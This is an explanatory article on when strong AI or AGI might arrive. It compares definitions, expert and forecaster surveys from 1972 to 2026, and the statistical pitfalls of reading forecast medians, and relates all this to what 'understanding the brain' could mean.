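# How far away is strong AI? Expert estimates, the limits of brain science, and the case for fifty to a hundred years

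## What do "strong AI" and "understanding the brain" mean, and how are the dates stated?

Strong AI is a machine that can do the whole range of intellectual work a human can do. Most researchers now call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Computer scientists, philosophers and professional forecasters have long estimated when it will arrive, and their answers range from a few years to centuries. People often also ask when scientists will understand the human brain, as if one answer would settle the other. Both questions are vague, because forecasters use several definitions of strong AI and "understanding the brain" can refer to achievements that might come decades apart.

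### Ability and consciousness

The philosopher John Searle coined the term "strong AI" in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), whose abstract introduces it with the words "what I will call 'strong' AI". He used it for the view that a computer with the right program really is a mind, that it literally understands things, and that its program explains how humans understand them. He contrasted this with the weak view, that the computer is useful to psychology as a tool for testing ideas about the mind.

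Searle's target was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate it, people answer no, although this isn't stated in the story, and Schank's program could give similar answers. To show that such answers are little evidence of understanding, Searle imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room with batches of Chinese text and an English rulebook for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. With practice, his written answers become as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands none of them. He argued that a computer running the same rules would understand no more than he does. One reply, which he attributed to Berkeley, was that the man is only part of a system, and the whole system understands. Searle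 answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese.

Philosophers still argue about that exchange, but for dating strong AI, Searle's initial assumption that the answers were perfect matters more. His argument therefore disputes only whether any understanding lies behind the answers, not the ability to produce them. A reader could accept every step and still expect a machine next year that does all the intellectual work a person can do. Forecasters use "strong AI" and "AGI" to mean this ability, and none of the definitions that follow mentions consciousness.

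### What forecasters count as strong AI

According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in a 1997 paper, for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and can be used wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg coined the term independently in 2001, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book. Gubrud defined AGI partly by comparison with the brain itself, but most later definitions leave out the brain and count the tasks or jobs a machine can do.

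Two of the most quoted definitions come from AI Impacts, a group that surveys researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) says high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour (FAOL) is about occupations rather than tasks, and exists when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than humans. Both definitions exclude work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. Both also include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so a job counts as automatable even if no employer has bought the machine.

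Respondents put FAOL more than half a century later than HLMI, although the two look almost equivalent, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The gap was 56 years in the newest round, according to Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ, but only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption, and only the FAOL question follows a series of questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that some respondents may picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks.

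The label HLMI also has a second, less demanding meaning. When Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed AI researchers in 2012 and 2013, they used it for machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the policy institute RAND, lists this definition alongside others, including the one in OpenAI's founding charter, which covers most economically valuable work.

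Other definitions leave out manual work. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments). Its post *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes AGI as a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote gives a looser version with no cost limit. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, requires AGI to match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They test this in ten areas, such as reasoning and memory, using adapted versions of human psychological tests. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo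 and Halstead forecast a much narrower milestone, the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

A machine with no body could do every desk job better and more cheaply than any human. If a pipe burst in the basement, it could explain the repair and order the parts, but it could not fix the pipe.

| Definition | Does the machine meet it? | Reason |
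|---|---|---|
| HLMI, in Grace and colleagues | No | Repairing a pipe is a task |
| FAOL, in Grace and colleagues | No | Plumbing is an occupation |
| HLMI, in Müller and Bostrom's survey | Unclear | It depends on whether desk jobs make up most professions |
| AGI, in OpenAI's charter | Unclear | It depends on how much of the valuable work happens at desks |
| AGI, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* | Yes, once it is on sale | Only non-physical work counts |
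| AGI, in *A Definition of AGI* | Very probably | The tests cover cognitive skills |

The desk machine is also strong AI in the plain sense, because it does all the intellectual work. Two forecasters could agree about everything that will happen in the next thirty years and still give dates decades apart, because one is predicting the desk machine and the other the robot plumber.

Dates can also refer to different stages of the same technology. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when people use it widely and when it measurably changes the economy. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right. Sarma and colleagues themselves confuse these stages when they describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, which the instruction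 about feasibility rules out.

### Four achievements in brain science

The phrase "understanding the brain" can refer to mapping a brain, simulating one, explaining how it produces thought, or explaining consciousness.

Mapping means producing a connectome, a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. A connectome does not by itself show what the cells do with the signals they receive, let alone what their activity means. Someone with the full circuit diagram of a chess computer still does not know why it moved its bishop. Neuroscientists could likewise complete the map of a human brain and have neither a working simulation of it nor an explanation of how it works.

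The most ambitious kind of simulation is whole brain emulation, a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain does. Its builders would need to know how the small parts respond to one another, but not what any circuit is for. If they copied the parts faithfully enough, the machine would do arithmetic and tell jokes, yet they would understand it no better than they understood the original brain. It is hard to see how anyone could copy a particular person's brain without some map of it, but a model of a generic human brain might need only statistical rules for the wiring.

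An explanation of thought would be a theory of how the brain remembers, reasons, plans and uses language, in terms that a person can follow and test. Such a theory could come before a full map of the brain's neurons. Gregor Mendel worked out rules of inheritance from pea plants long before anyone knew the structure of DNA, and psychologists might find the principles of memory without tracing every neuron. Imitating a human ability does not by itself explain how people do it. Searle also made this objection to Schank's program, arguing that even if a program answers questions about stories as people would, nobody had yet shown that people produce their answers in the same way.

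That leaves consciousness, the fact that some brain activity comes with experience. A burn, for example, hurts as well as making the hand pull back. A complete account of how the brain solves problems might not explain why the burn hurts. Researchers might also establish which brain processes come with experience while still having no idea how a brain composes a sentence. A simulation would not settle the matter either. Searle's argument concerned understanding rather than pain, but he held that it applied to any computer simulation of human mental phenomena.

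### How to read a date

A timeline is a forecaster's prediction of when AI will reach a stated level. Ideally, it is a spread of probabilities over years, which survey organisers can collect in two ways. They can fix the probabilities and ask for years. Müller and Bostrom did this, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), by asking when the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Or they can fix the years and ask for the chance that AI will reach the level within, say, ten, twenty and fifty years. AI Impacts gives each version to half of its respondents and combines the answers, because the fixed-years version yields later dates and nobody knows which is more accurate.

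Here is an invented opinion, held by one forecaster in 2026.

| By the end of | Her chance that strong AI exists |
|---|---|
| 2035 | 10% |
| 2045 | 35% |
| 2055 | 50% |
| 2075 | 70% |
| 2100 | 80% |
| 2125 | 90% |

Her 10% year is 2035, her 50% year (the median) is 2055 and her 90% year is 2125. The remaining 10% covers later years and the possibility that strong AI never arrives. Her median means that she thinks strong AI is as likely to arrive by 2055 as it is to arrive later or never. She gives the ten years to 2055 a 15% chance in total, or about 1.5% for 2055 itself, so a newspaper would be wrong to report that she expects strong AI in that year. The decade she considers most likely is 2036 to 2045, at 25%. If strong AI arrived in 2040 or 2090, that would not show that she had been wrong. A government that needs ten years to prepare might reasonably care more about her 10% year than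 about her median.

A forecast date also depends on what the forecaster is asked to assume. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it is that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in which year they expect this if it happens. The second answer is a conditional forecast, one that depends on an assumption. Our invented forecaster would give an 80% chance of strong AI by 2100. Half of that is 40%, which her probability reaches in about 2048 if it rises evenly between the rows of the table. With the same beliefs, she would answer 2048 if told to assume that strong AI arrives by 2100, and 2055 if not. The HLMI dates are also conditional, because they assume that science continues without major disruption.

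A group's median needs a second look, because there is more than one way to make it. One is to line up everybody's own 50% year and take the middle one. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes another. The analysts fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each respondent's three answers, which gives that person's probability F(t) that the milestone has arrived by year t. They then average the curves of all n respondents,

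F̄(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n,

and look for the year in which the average reaches 50%. Take just two respondents, one certain that strong AI will arrive in the 2030s and the other certain that it will arrive in the 2090s. Their average curve reaches 50% at the end of the 2030s and stays there for half a century, although neither of them thinks that anything will happen in that time. A group curve can therefore conceal a quarrel. The shaded band that often surrounds such a curve does not reveal it either. Grace and colleagues warn that their band became narrower between 2022 and 2023 because more people answered, and not because the answers converged.

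Many well-known dates come from an interview or a talk and were given without a probability distribution. Someone who said "fifty years away" in 2026 may have meant a median, which puts half of the probability before 2076. They may have meant "at least fifty years", a lower bound that puts very little probability before then. Or they may have used the phrase to mean "not in my lifetime", without making an estimate. Habit can also shape the number. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of past predictions, based on limited data, in which forecasters tended to place AGI some 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they were asked.

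### When one date depends on the other

If neuroscientists need until 2100 to explain how the brain produces thought, nothing follows about strong AI unless we also assume that nobody can build it before that explanation exists. Under that assumption, 2100 is the earliest possible date for strong AI, and engineers might need decades more to turn the explanation into a machine. Otherwise, they could succeed in 2035 or in 2300.

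The premise also has to specify which achievement strong AI requires. A team emulating a brain needs a simulation and almost certainly a map, but not a theory of thought. A team training a program on text and problems might need none of the four achievements. Searle believed that a real mind requires the causal powers of a brain and that no program is enough by itself, which ties strong AI in his sense closely to biology. His conclusion does not apply to a machine that only has to do the work. For strong AI as an ability, brain science determines the date only if building strong AI requires it, and researchers disagree about whether it does.

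## When do AI researchers and forecasters expect human-level AI?

AI researchers have been predicting when human-level machines will arrive for more than fifty years. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled people at a lecture series at University College London. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that most of them thought something like human-level machine intelligence would take fifty years or longer. Few people would say that such a machine existed by 2022, so the majority was right, though "fifty years or longer" is a cautious answer with no upper limit.

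Researchers now expect a shorter wait, at least for a machine that can do every task. Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys in 2016 and 2022 gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by about 2060, and by the end of 2024 that date had moved to 2042. The dates are much later when AI Impacts asks about occupations instead of tasks, and most forecasts of fifty to a hundred years from now come from that question.

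### The surveys up to 2022

In 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and colleagues surveyed participants at the second Conference on Artificial General Intelligence. Most expected human-level AI in the coming decades, which is unsurprising because people who attend a conference on AGI are likely to be optimistic about it.

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom wrote to a more mixed group of 549 people in 2012 and 2013: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two AGI conferences, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the hundred most cited authors in the field. Of these, 170 replied. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of HLMI around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075, and the people from the AGI conferences gave the earliest dates. But the survey used the less demanding definition of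 HLMI, which covers only most human professions, so a respondent could answer 2045 and still expect some professions, such as surgery or plumbing, to employ people for the rest of the century.

AI Impacts began its series in 2016 with the stricter definition, which covers every task. Katja Grace has led all four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as she writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first round, for which she and her colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. The 352 who replied gave a combined forecast of a 10% chance of HLMI within nine years, by 2025, and a 50% chance within 45 years, by 2061.

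Newspapers often report such results as a number of years, which goes out of date. "Forty-five years away" in 2016 is 35 years away in 2026. The respondents also gave a 10% chance that machines would do every task better than people by 2025. Most researchers would agree that this did not happen, but that doesn't show the forecast was wrong, because an event with a one in ten chance usually fails to happen.

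The 2016 respondents expected full automation of labour far later than human-level AI, with a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122. That puts the 50% date at 2138, although Grace and colleagues give 2136 in their later paper. Every survey round since has also shown a wide gap between the two forecasts.

In late 2019, Zhang, Horowitz and colleagues asked AI researchers a looser question, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They defined human-level machine intelligence as machines that can do "every or almost every task" that humans can do now. Even with this looser definition, the combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2060, practically the same as in 2016. The team also resurveyed some of the people who had answered the AI Impacts survey three years earlier. This group's 50% year had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was so small that the change was not statistically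 significant, so it is weak evidence that anyone had become more doubtful.

AI Impacts repeated its survey between June and August 2022 with almost identical questions (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). It again wrote to people who had recently published at ICML and NeurIPS (formerly NIPS), and 738 responded. They gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. The 50% year for HLMI had moved only one year earlier in six years, while the 50% year for FAOL had moved later, to 2164. Anyone reading the surveys in the summer of 2022 could fairly have concluded that researchers had expected HLMI around 2060 for some time.

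### Why the 2023 result was so different

The next round took place in October 2023. AI Impacts sought out people who had published in 2022 at six leading venues, up from two in the previous round, and had working email addresses for 18,459 of them. It first tested the survey on two random groups of about a thousand addresses each, offering payment to only one group. After comparing the response rates, it decided to offer every participant $50. In all, 2,778 people answered at least one question, or 15% of those with working addresses. Researchers with more than a thousand citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person invited, so the most prominent people are somewhat underrepresented.

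To keep the survey short, the organisers gave each person a random selection of the questions. That left 1,714 answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL.

The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For full automation of labor (FAOL), it gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. The 50% dates were 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for FAOL than in the 2022 forecast.

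The four venues the organisers added do not explain the change, because researchers from those venues gave much the same answers as researchers from NeurIPS and ICML. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. Grace and colleagues compared the two surveys among respondents who had named years for fixed probabilities, using Yuen's test, which sets aside the most extreme answers before comparing averages. If opinion had not changed, a difference as large as the one they found for HLMI would turn up about once in ten thousand surveys (p = 0.0001), and the one for FAOL about once in two hundred (p = 0.0052).

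So opinion among AI researchers had shifted. Between the two rounds, OpenAI released ChatGPT, campaigners published two widely signed open letters about the dangers of AI, and governments began to discuss regulation. Researchers might have brought their dates forward because they had tried the new systems or because their colleagues had started to sound worried, and the survey answers don't show which reason applied.

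The dates for particular tasks moved much less. Respondents also estimated when AI would be able to do 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a pop song good enough for the Top 40. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get an AI to do it within a year if it chose to. For the 32 tasks that were also in the 2022 survey, the 50% year moved earlier by an average of one year, and for 11 of them it moved later. Respondents already expected most of the tasks within about a decade, so most of those dates could not have moved thirteen years earlier. Still, the researchers seem to have changed their minds less about what AI would do next than about how far it had to go after that.

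Respondents in 2023 expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants later than respondents in 2016 had. AI researcher was the only one of the survey's four occupations for which the expected date became earlier.

### What lies behind the year 2047

The 2047 forecast combines two sets of answers that were far apart. Respondents who named years for fixed probabilities gave HLMI a 50% chance within 17 years, by about 2040, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put the same chance at 34 years, or about 2057. Even the later date was slightly earlier than the combined forecast from 2022, so the shift between the surveys holds for either version of the question.

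Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the individual curves and merging them both require judgement.

Grace and colleagues also asked people how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it, and used the answers to project how long the rest would take. For example, if someone had worked on speech recognition for ten years and thought the area had covered half of the distance in that time, the other half would take ten more years at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, or 2042, which is fairly close to the 24 years people gave when asked directly about HLMI and far from the 93 years they gave for FAOL. The calculation assumes a steady pace, but 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and only 17% said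 it had been faster in the first half. It also covers one area at a time, and human-level speech recognition and vision would not add up to a machine that can do everything.

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers with a first degree from an Asian university expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with a first degree from a North American one.

### The fourth round, from December 2024

AI Impacts carried out its fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio.hu reports that the organisers sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at the same six venues. They received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580, after removing people they had invited by mistake. About a tenth of those invited replied, a figure that SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*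 also reports.

At the end of 2024, the forecast was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 forecast. For full automation of labor (FAOL), the 50% year was 2098, 18 years earlier than in 2023. The 50% year for HLMI was 18 years away, down from 45 years in the 2016 forecast.

The wait did not shrink steadily. Between 2016 and 2022 it shortened almost entirely because time passed, and then it dropped by more than a third in little more than a year. Nobody could have predicted the 2023 result from the earlier rounds, and the four rounds together are a poor basis for predicting the fifth. If the wait kept shrinking at the average rate of 27 years in eight, it would reach zero in about 2030, but the uneven record makes that projection unreliable.

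The answers were also 21 months old when they were published, and AI had changed a good deal in the meantime. The organisers believe their list of authors includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less and less at the six venues. Portfolio.hu reports that the leaders of those companies expect much faster progress than the median expert. If their researchers agree, including more of them in the survey would probably have produced an earlier date. But people may have joined these companies because they already believed that AGI was close.

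### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

AI Impacts surveys different researchers each time, all of whom publish on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute instead keeps a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The panel's eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, so its answers are more than a year newer than those from AI Impacts.

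The forecasts in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* use the institute's demanding definition of AGI. To qualify, a system must be for sale at a limited price and do nearly all the work of every desk occupation better than a 90th-percentile professional did in 2025.

The median expert thought it 80% likely that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median forecast was a 25% chance of agreement by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster also thought agreement before 2100 was 80% likely and, on the same assumption, gave a 50% chance by 2047.

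The year 2050 is therefore not the year by which the experts see an even chance of AGI, because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never reaches agreement this century. To put that back, one multiplies:

P(by year t) = P(before 2100) × P(by year t, if before 2100)

| Year | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Multiplied by 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

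An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the values for 2050 and 2065, so if the probability rises evenly between those years, the overall median falls near 2057. The same correction would also make the superforecasters' 2047 date some years later.

The result is only approximate, because 80% and 2050 are medians of two separate lists of answers, and the person in the middle of one list need not be in the middle of the other. Take three invented experts:

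| Expert | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| Ben | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Clara | 60% | 50% | 30% |

The median of the first column is 80% and the median of the second is 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the median of the three experts' own overall chances is 30%, Clara's figure. With real data the error might be smaller or go in the other direction, and we would need the individual answers to find out. The published medians don't support an estimate much more precise than "some time in the 2050s".

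The forecast date also depends on when most of the panellists accept that a system meets the definition. If that took three years, the date would be three years after AGI itself arrived.

The same people expect much less delay in software. METR, a research organisation, measures AI models by how long a human expert would need for the tasks they can complete. The panel's median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public 2037. So the experts expect about twenty years between an AI that can usually complete a day's programming and one that most of them would call AGI. They presumably think that other desk work is harder for machines than programming, or that the last few tasks in each occupation will take a long time to automate.

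Both groups may underestimate the pace of progress here. When the survey began, the best model could manage tasks of an hour and a half at that success rate, and both groups' median forecasts for the end of 2026 were about three and a half hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a result of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews 18 months of forecasts and concludes that superforecasters underestimated progress more than AI experts did.

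### Groups that expect AGI within about ten years

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast. In late July 2026, its forecast for the "first general AI system", based on about 1,900 forecasters, was October 2032. To qualify, a system must pass several tests, including a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell it from a human, and the assembly of a model car from written instructions. The forecast for "weakly general AI", which has easier tests, was August 2028. A machine could pass all these tests without being able to do the work of a good lawyer or nurse, which is probably one reason the dates are so soon.

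People who work on the dangers of AI give similar dates. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and the study of existential risk answered a survey before the Summit on Existential Security. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. Many of them chose their careers because they thought powerful AI might come soon, so early dates are to be expected from this group. They may still be right, and they may have studied the question more closely than most machine learning researchers have. But the survey measures what this community believes, and a random sample of AI researchers would very likely have given a later year.

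In the newest poll, 22.3% of respondents said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. Only 3.9% thought it impossible. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI, including papers without peer review. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. The Romanian site Playtech reports the results in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

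The first two groups add up to 46.6%, and the next group brings the total to 66%, so the middle respondent expects AGI in three to five years, between 2029 and 2031. These percentages show how many people chose each answer, but not how confident they were. A respondent who ticked "three to five years" may have been almost certain or may have been picking the least bad option. AI Impacts would have asked her how likely she thought each date was.

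The Cybernews respondents and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave answers two decades apart in surveys less than half a year apart. Some of the gap may come from who took part, since 103 people are a small sample and the experts on the panel include economists and policy researchers. But the surveys also asked different questions. Cybernews asked about a wide range of tasks at the level of a trained person, while the institute asked about every desk occupation at the level of someone near the top of that occupation, at a limited price. A researcher could reasonably tell Cybernews that human-level AI already exists and give the institute a date of 2045.

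### The dates side by side

| Source | Asked | Who answered | What has to exist | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 AI researchers and conference participants | Machines that can do most human professions | 2040–2050 |
| *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* | 2016 | 352 machine learning authors | HLMI (every task) | 2061 |
| *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* | 2016 | The same survey | FAOL (every occupation) | 2138 |
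| Zhang, Horowitz and colleagues | 2019 | AI and machine learning researchers | Machines that can do every or almost every task | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2022 | 738 machine learning authors | HLMI | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2022 | The same survey | FAOL | 2164 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | 2,778 AI authors | HLMI | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | The same survey | FAOL | 2116 |
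| Portfolio.hu, on AI Impacts | December 2024 | 1,580 AI authors | HLMI | 2042 |
| Portfolio.hu, on AI Impacts | December 2024 | The same survey | FAOL | 2098 |
| Summit on Existential Security | February 2026 | 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk | AGI | 2033 |
| *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* | April–May 2026 | AI experts | A majority of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050 if before 2100; about 2057 overall |
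| *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* | April–May 2026 | Superforecasters | The same | 2047 if before 2100 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | About 1,900 forecasters | A system that passes a list of tests | 2032 |
| Playtech, on Cybernews | October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | AGI (a wide range of intellectual tasks) | 2029–2031 (middle answer) |

Counting from 2026, fifty to a hundred years means 2076 to 2126. Only two of the 50% years in the table fall in that period, 2098 and 2116, both for FAOL. The FAOL dates from the 2016 and 2022 surveys are later. All the dates for HLMI and AGI are earlier, including the 2061 estimate made a decade ago. The closest to an exception is 2076, from the small group that Zhang, Horowitz and colleagues resurveyed in 2019.

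Forecasters whose 50% year falls before 2076 can still allow for a much longer wait. On the converted figures, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts see a 60% chance that most of the panel will agree by 2065 that AGI exists. If that probability then rises evenly until 2100, it reaches about 66% by 2076. The median expert on this panel would therefore give roughly a one-in-three chance that AGI, by this measure, is more than fifty years away.

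## How far can these forecasts be trusted?

Nobody can check a forecast for 2057 yet, but we can check whether researchers give the same answer when the question is worded differently, and whether earlier forecasts came true. The wording affects their answers a great deal. The record of earlier forecasts is short and mixed, but in the past few years forecasters have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

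### Tasks and occupations

In 2023 AI Impacts asked random subsets of one pool of researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL), yet the combined 50% dates were 69 years apart, 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. The gap was 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and, according to figures from Portfolio.hu, 56 at the end of 2024.

Grace and colleagues cannot explain the gap, and the explanations they consider are not equally good. One is the assumption of undisrupted science, which only the HLMI question included. Take a respondent whose own answers match the combined forecasts. Her chance of HLMI rises from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, so it is about 30% in 2037, and she gives FAOL a 10% chance by that year. If she regards the two as one event, and only the fear of disruption separates them, then

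0.10 = 0.30 × P(no disruption by 2037).

She must therefore see a two-in-three chance that some disaster will have stopped AI research by 2037. If the research stopped for good, FAOL would have at most a one-in-three chance of ever arriving, but she gives it 50% by 2116. A disaster that only delayed research would fit her answers better, but she would still have to expect one within 14 years, and it is hard to believe that many AI researchers do.

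The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation. After dating particular jobs, respondents named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated and estimated a date for it. They then had a hard case fresh in their minds when they reached the question about all occupations. People asked about "every task" had no such prompt and may have overlooked the difficult ones. If so, the later date could be the more careful answer, or a single hard example could have pushed it too far into the future.

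The suggestion that respondents pictured physical work when they thought of occupations is less convincing, because the jobs they named as the last to go were mostly not manual. Computing and mathematics came first, with 91 mentions, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. (That AI researchers expect computing jobs to last longest may tell us something about AI researchers.)

The only survey medians that support an estimate of fifty to a hundred years are for FAOL, so they depend on an unexplained wording effect. The same doubt applies to the HLMI dates, so it is not a reason to prefer them.

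### Naming a year or naming a probability

Half of the 2023 respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and the other half named years for fixed probabilities. The first group put an even chance of HLMI 34 years away, twice as far as the second group did. Respondents in 2016 and 2022 showed the same pattern.

Respondents were assigned to the groups at random, so the form of the question almost certainly caused the difference. Part of the difference may come from the analysis. If someone gives HLMI a 30% chance within 40 years, the longest period in the question, she never says when the chance would reach 50%, so the analysts have to estimate that year from a fitted curve.

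The 17-year difference is larger than the 13 years by which the combined date moved between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The combined date itself therefore can't be trusted, but the change between rounds is still informative, because both rounds mixed the two forms of the question and any bias from the wording should affect both dates similarly.

Wording can change estimates of very unlikely events far more. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Those who saw examples of the odds of rare events gave estimates nearly a million times lower than the others did. AI researchers have more practice with numbers, and their estimates may be steadier. But in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about 200 of the 2,752 people who answered the questions about dates gave probabilities that fell over time, even though the chance that something has happened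 by 2050 cannot be lower than the chance that it has happened by 2040.

### Who answers

The 15% response rate in 2023 is low but normal for a survey of this kind. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26% and implies a rate of around 10% for mailings to more than 20,000 people. A low rate distorts the result only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't.

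The organisers tried to prevent this by describing the topic vaguely, as "the future of AI progress". They then looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. People in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate. Most of these characteristics had no statistically significant connection with the dates people gave for HLMI.

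Respondents with a first degree from Asia were an exception. They expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest and gave about 39% of the answers. If the response rate for Asia applies to them, their true share was about 46%, and correcting for this would bring the combined date forward by less than a year.

The organisers could not compare the opinions of those who replied with those of people who did not. Among researchers with the same job and the same number of citations, those who find AGI more exciting may be more likely to open the email. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts can't have dominated the sample, but few of the dates came from people who had studied the question closely.

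Smaller polls without such precautions have produced very different results. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, 41% of respondents said that computers would need more than fifty years to "simulate every aspect of human intelligence", and another 41% said it would never happen. Three years later, most respondents at a conference on AGI expected human-level AI within decades. According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, many of the 2006 respondents were probably students, and some may have thought the question included consciousness. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011) reported a median estimate of 2050 but concedes that a small study of a self-selected group "doesn’t prove anything in particular".

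Employees of the leading AI companies tend to give earlier dates. They see unreleased models and internal results, so they may know more, but they also have money and reputations staked on rapid progress, which may bias their forecasts. The 2023 survey cannot separate these reasons. Grace and colleagues mention no difference in dates between industry and academia, but industry includes everyone with a company job, such as researchers at banks, who have no more access to unreleased models than professors do.

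Academics have less computing power and often work on the problems that current systems fail at. They could therefore be better judges of what these systems lack, or they could be a year behind on what the systems can already do.

It is hard to tell whether safety researchers' early dates reflect their choice of career or what they have learned since. Grace and colleagues had the same problem when they asked about the effects of HLMI. Of those who had thought a lot about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, 71% saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, against 34% of those who had thought little about it. Thinking about the subject may have made the first group more worried, or they may have thought about it more because they were already worried.

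### Old predictions

The period covered by the fifty-year estimates in Donald Michie's 1972 poll has now passed. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, the participants were 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence, and Michie may not have run the poll himself. Their estimates were split roughly evenly between twenty years, fifty years and more than fifty.

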